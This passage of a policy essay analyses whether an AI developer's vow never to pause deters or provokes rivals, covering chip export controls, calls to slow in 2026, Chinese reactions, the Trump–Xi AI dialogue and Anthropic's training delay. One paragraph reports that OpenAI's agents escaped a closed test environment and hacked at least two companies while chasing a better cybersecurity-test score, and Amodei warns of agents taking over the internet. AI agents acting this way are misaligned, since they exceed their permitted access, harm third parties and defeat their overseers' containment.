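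This last belief connects their argument to the vow. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a strategic actor could deter rivals by imitating a fanatic, but under MAIM a convincing imitation would provoke sabotage. If the actor stopped when the sabotage began, it would lose its reputation. A real fanatic would continue, and the conflict would escalate.

### What the vow does to a rival's choices

If sabotage works, a developer known for never pausing is more likely to face it. A rival has little reason to wait and no reason to believe that a warning will be enough. The developer also loses the advantage of advancing gradually, because a rival that is unsure whether a small step matters will worry more about it if the developer has promised never to stop.

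An actor could combine its vow with a threat to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe this option for the United States, which could commit to massive retaliation, fortify its data centres and hide how far its projects had advanced. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It might work against a rival that fears escalation. However, fortification takes years, and Powell's logic suggests that a worried rival would want to strike before the work was finished.

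In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. These are rough personal estimates, and multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance of the full sequence.

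The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that these attacks happen and the United States does not back down. If a vow never to pause removed any chance of backing down, the second figure would rise to 42 per cent unless the vow also made China less willing to attack. To keep it at 17 per cent, the vow would have to cut China's willingness to attack from 60 to 24 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much more the vow would have to deter China just to offset the lost chance of backing down.

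If sabotage doesn't work, the rival can still race, bargain or restrict the actor's supplies. It can also prepare to live with an opponent that has more advanced AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something like this for the United States. It proposes making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. A rival that did this would neither surrender nor attack, so the actor would gain little from its vow.

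Because the actor has vowed not to pause, bargaining would have to be about how it uses its AI. Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new system without that rule. But he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. Most other promises have the weakness Powell identified, because a country with overwhelming power could break them with few consequences.

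Mueller adds that racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, although restraint may not change a rival's opinion much. He argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. An actor that will never pause can still offer that kind of bargain over trade or access to its technology, but the rival must believe that the actor will honour it after winning.

### Cutting off the chips

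A country can slow a rival without violence by restricting its supplies. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them, though it has repeatedly changed the rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American efforts as meant to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the thinking behind this policy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it. They decided that America had to stop China from getting there first. This applied the logic of preventive war to trade, because they feared a large, fast shift in power and tried to prevent it. Officials also wanted to keep the chips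 from China's armed forces.

Effective controls can reduce the temptation to attack. In the calculation above, the state is certain that its rival will never pause. It fights if it expects to lose 20 points of its share, but it would wait if chip controls reduced the expected loss to 7 points. But the restricted state sees its own position getting worse, so controls that reassure Washington about China's rise may make American AI look more threatening to Beijing.

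Controls also avoid some of MAIM's problems. Chips are easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure, and a government can restrict them long before any project becomes dangerous. For similar reasons, MIRI would rather draw red lines around the production of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power than around automated research. Smuggling remains a problem, and a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to learn to make them.

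Chip controls may do more than a vow to persuade a rival to hold back. According to *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, whether China races will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it would be to catch up. A shortage of chips makes catching up harder whatever the leader intends, while a vow shows only that the leader intends to continue. But Washington has not settled on how far to go. In September 2026, CNAS (2026) still treated whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips as open to debate.

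The country that controls the supplies benefits most from this option. China can withhold materials from America, though it can't cut off access to chips that American companies design. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in electronics and weapons. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce.

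Unlike the bombing of a data centre, export controls are reversible, so a government can offer to lift them in return for a concession. This is useful only with a rival that might change course. If Washington believed that China would never slow down, it would have no reason to offer chips in exchange for restraint, so a Chinese vow never to pause would help keep the controls in place.

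## How AI companies and governments reacted to vows to race and offers to slow

Winning the AI race has been official American policy since 2025, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies offered to slow down. Rivals reacted publicly to both, but their reactions are weak evidence of what they thought. Officials often speak to audiences at home, companies plan budgets long in advance, and nobody knows what the Chinese government would have done if American officials had talked less about winning.

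### What China did after America promised to win

China's ambitions in AI are older than these American promises. In July 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, thought the country had its "Sputnik moment" when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. On that account, China was reacting to a foreign system's abilities rather than to a vow to race.

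The spending announcements of early 2025 are harder to interpret. On 23 January, two days after the launch of Stargate, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) in financing over five years. The bank is unlikely to have drawn up a five-year plan in two days, though the timing makes it look like a reply. The government had also set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund on 17 January, before Trump took office. In February, Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon spent more than twice that in 2025 alone, so Alibaba was far from matching its American competitors. It may have been responding mainly to DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model had set off a rush of demand for AI in China that January.

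Chinese officials seldom answered the American vow with one of their own. Three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at an annual conference in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In August the State Council set targets for spreading AI through the economy under AI Plus, a programme Li had announced in March 2024. China could meet those targets without building the world's most capable model.

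Specialists on Chinese policy mostly point to causes other than American speeches. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in July 2025 that Beijing loosens or tightens its control of AI depending on the economy's health and how far it thinks Chinese technology lags. American chip controls mattered too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Still, talk of American dominance may be one reason Chinese leaders worry about lagging.

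In one case, an American official's remarks seem to have changed Chinese policy. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America was not selling China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that senior Chinese leaders had found this insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Regulators also had security concerns, and Beijing already wanted to help its own chipmakers. But if the report is right, Lutnick's boast made Beijing more determined to stop relying on American technology. The episode is only indirect evidence about the effect of vowing never to pause, since Lutnick made no such vow.

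The American promises did not drive China out of frontier AI. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence, despite having much less computing power.

### The calls to slow

Calls to slow increased within the American AI industry in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause, the first such explicit request from a frontier laboratory, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, because competition was too intense for any laboratory to slow alone. OpenAI helped with the wording, and Altman told reporters that he had discussed the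 need to slow with White House officials.

That same month, OpenAI did pause training its models, without its rivals doing the same. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced the pause.

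OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company will stop without any promise from its rivals if it is frightened enough. It gave anyone who had believed OpenAI would never pause a reason to doubt that. But the pause doesn't refute the petition, because stopping to deal with a failure is different from slowing down for years while competitors catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

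The essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
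- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting in evaluators, which makes a company easier to trust but doesn't slow it down. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. His offer to slow was therefore conditional from the start, and a rival could accept it in principle without changing anything.

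### Who agreed, and what they did

The next table compares what industry leaders said about the proposal with what their companies are known to have done by early December.

| Leader | Response in September | Later action |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and wanted a compact between Washington and Beijing | Scaled back development, by an unclear amount |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Agreed | No delay known |
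| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed | No delay known |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed new laws and told companies to run fast | Nvidia released software to prevent AI security incidents |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Made the proposal | Brought in evaluators and delayed a training run |

OpenAI is the only competitor reported to have slowed down soon after Amodei's essay. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman "dialed back" OpenAI's development that month and wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness". He also said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google, as Gonzalez reported. However, he might have done the same without the essay, since OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face breach two months earlier and he had been talking about slowing since July.

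Musk gave up very little by agreeing. A company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and it loses nothing by praising a plan that doesn't yet bind it. Google and SpaceX may still have been sincere, even though neither took visible action, because the consumers' antitrust lawsuit gave the companies a legal reason not to be seen acting together.

### Why Beijing objected

China's government replied two days after the essay. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development instead. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had already called the essay a disguised Cold War containment policy.

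Guo was answering an unequal offer, so his response does not by itself show that China refuses to slow down. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and had urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He had also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. American agencies had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which China's commerce ministry denied. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing saw irony in Washington asking for cooperation while limiting the computing power that cooperation would require.

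Even a slowdown that applied equally to both countries would favour the one in front. Amodei later wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries halved their speed, China would need 12 to 24 months to reach America's current level. China would be safer from an accident but spend twice as long at a disadvantage. Beijing might therefore regard an offer as fair only if it included something else, such as access to chips or a promise about how America would use its lead.

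Amodei was also poorly placed to make such an offer because he runs a company and could not relax export controls or bind the American government. Anthropic had separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Guo's reply is therefore better evidence of how Beijing saw this proposal and its sender than of whether China would join a pause on other terms.

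### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump did not sound ready to slow down either. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Xi nevertheless came to Washington for a summit on 24 September. AI had been on the agenda at trade talks between American and Chinese officials a few days earlier.

The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which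 incidents were serious enough for the channel.

Neither country promised to slow. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue still involved no commitment to slow development.

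Beijing's tone had changed by then. Guo, who had complained of fear-mongering two weeks earlier, said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The change may be because the American government had in the meantime offered an arrangement that treated both countries alike. But the arrangement required almost nothing of China, so Guo's statement doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an equal offer that required substantial concessions.

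Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two days earlier, neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due that month. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

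Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was placing new curbs on AI chips. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that these curbs would test the improved relationship.

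These meetings are evidence against the simple prediction that nobody will negotiate with an actor that insists on racing, since Xi negotiated with a president who talked constantly about winning. But they discussed accidents and the military use of AI, not the speed of development. In that respect, the talks resembled the non-aggression pacts that states sign with neighbours whose leaders they think are mad.

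Xi's support for coordination is also hard to interpret. The country that is behind usually has more to gain from rules that restrain the country ahead, so Xi could sincerely want them without being willing to slow China down. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how valuable AI is for competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take strong action together.

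### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had itself delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted time to improve security and make the model behave more reliably. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

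The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, because research continues while the large training run is on hold. Lifland thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect.

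Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland's group thought this could matter more. It estimated that keeping the rule while AI progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

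The delay is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do than of a real slowdown. A rival judging Anthropic's sincerity might pay more attention to its staffing. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving from core development to safety and monitoring. A company that reassigns skilled researchers gives up the work they could otherwise have done.

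On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He thought China was very unlikely to join, "but we should try" (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow AI through their own rules and hold China back with export controls, while China would slow down by itself because AI threatened the Communist Party's power.

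This is close to the conditional reputation that did well in the payoff tables, since Anthropic would stop if everyone else did. Amodei had also written in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the headline of 杨's article translates as "Unless the whole world pauses AI research together, we won't stop either", and a Chinese reader who saw only that could take the conditional offer for a vow to race. The offer is also less attractive to Beijing if the alternative Amodei expects is a slowdown in which America tries to keep its lead.

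### Three kinds of critic

Some critics think Anthropic benefits from its own proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but pointed out that Amodei wanted the government to require practices Anthropic had already adopted. Karpf also doubted that evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn much less than the employees they sit beside, they will eventually want jobs at the company. Bank supervisors can do similar work because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines.

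David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a harsher accusation in October 2025, saying that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". Beijing's spokesman also used the word "fear-mongering" 11 months later. Officials in Washington and Beijing could thus both dismiss a warning about AI by questioning the motives of whoever gave it.

The charge of self-interest explains some of the facts well. Karpf noted that Anthropic was not worried enough to postpone selling its shares, and it did list them in November. But if the plan mainly helped Anthropic against other leading companies, Altman and Musk's support for it is odd. They would have more reason to support it if it protected all the large companies against newcomers, or if they were worried too. The six-week delay in training also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, though less than its length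 suggests.

Other critics, including Trump and Huang, think slowing is dangerous because China would take the lead. Amodei partly agrees. He wants an extra year or two for safety work, but by his own estimate America's lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Unless China slowed down too, America could use up its whole lead and still be up to 18 months short of the time he wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That reply is convincing for a delay of a few weeks but much less so for a delay of two years.

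A third group wants Amodei to go further. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, so he wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China by other means. Under this plan, if China had a reputation for never pausing, America would end its own pause and have a reason to obstruct Chinese AI.

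Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic's hope that other companies will copy its safety practices. Anthropic has more influence over them if it leads, but competing for the lead also encourages them to go faster.

### Staff, voters and legislators

A vow never to stop can also alarm people at home, and in 2026 some of the companies' own researchers were openly worried about the pace of development. One Anthropic researcher resigned that September in protest at what he considered reckless risks, ABC News reported, and a senior safety researcher who remained estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the 1,200 people who signed the July petition. They were asking the government to restrain their own employers, which makes it harder for any of these companies to appear unstoppable.

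American voters have never been enthusiastic about racing. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development. People can give that answer without caring much about AI, so it doesn't prove that they would base their vote on it.

Some legislators reacted directly to the idea of a race. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws argued in 2025 that a patchwork of rules would help China win, but the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. California passed a law that September requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the race itself as a reason for a moratorium on building data centres, which he said were powering an "unregulated sprint" to develop AI.

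Most opposition to data centres comes from more ordinary concerns, such as electricity bills, water and noise. Residents would probably complain about these even if the companies spoke modestly about their plans. According to Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion between late March and June 2025. Racing made the problem worse mainly because companies wanted to build so much at once.

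Visible opposition at home makes an American vow never to pause harder for Beijing to believe, just as it makes a leader's threats less credible. American presidents can overrule some of this opposition but can't hide it. China's government faces much less open pressure, so outsiders would find a Chinese vow harder to check and perhaps easier to believe.

### Other explanations for the same events

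Several events in 2026 could have changed the companies' behaviour even if no rival had talked about racing or slowing. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The White House later published an accord on "super intelligence" that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his outside evaluators. These events could have led the companies to expect regulation, and companies that expect it often volunteer for a mild version first.

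Incidents probably explain why AI companies slow down better than rivals' statements do. OpenAI paused right after its own agents caused a breach, when no competitor had offered to do the same, and Amodei gave that breach as one of his two reasons for writing. He and Altman had similar evidence of danger, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently. If fear of accidents slows companies down, a rival's vow never to pause would affect them mainly by making them less willing to slow down alone.

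The sale of Anthropic's shares complicates matters further, because a company preparing to list wants to look both responsible and certain to grow. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the training delay, so the announcement cannot have been meant to attract buyers for the offering. It could still have been meant for regulators or for researchers thinking of leaving.

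The year's events show that a leading laboratory can pause training without a promise from its rivals, and that China will negotiate about AI with an American government that says it must win. But nobody facing a rival that was ready to stop made a firm vow never to pause and backed it with a sacrifice, so the year provides no direct evidence of whether such a vow would make the rival give way or speed up. China has also not had to respond to an offer to slow down on equal terms.

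Better evidence may come when Anthropic's six-week delay ends in January 2027. If OpenAI or Google has postponed a large training run by then without an accident of its own, Anthropic's example may have influenced it. If they have used the delay to pull ahead, Anthropic will find it harder to justify another one. Either outcome would be hard to interpret, because companies plan large training runs months in advance and seldom announce when they begin.
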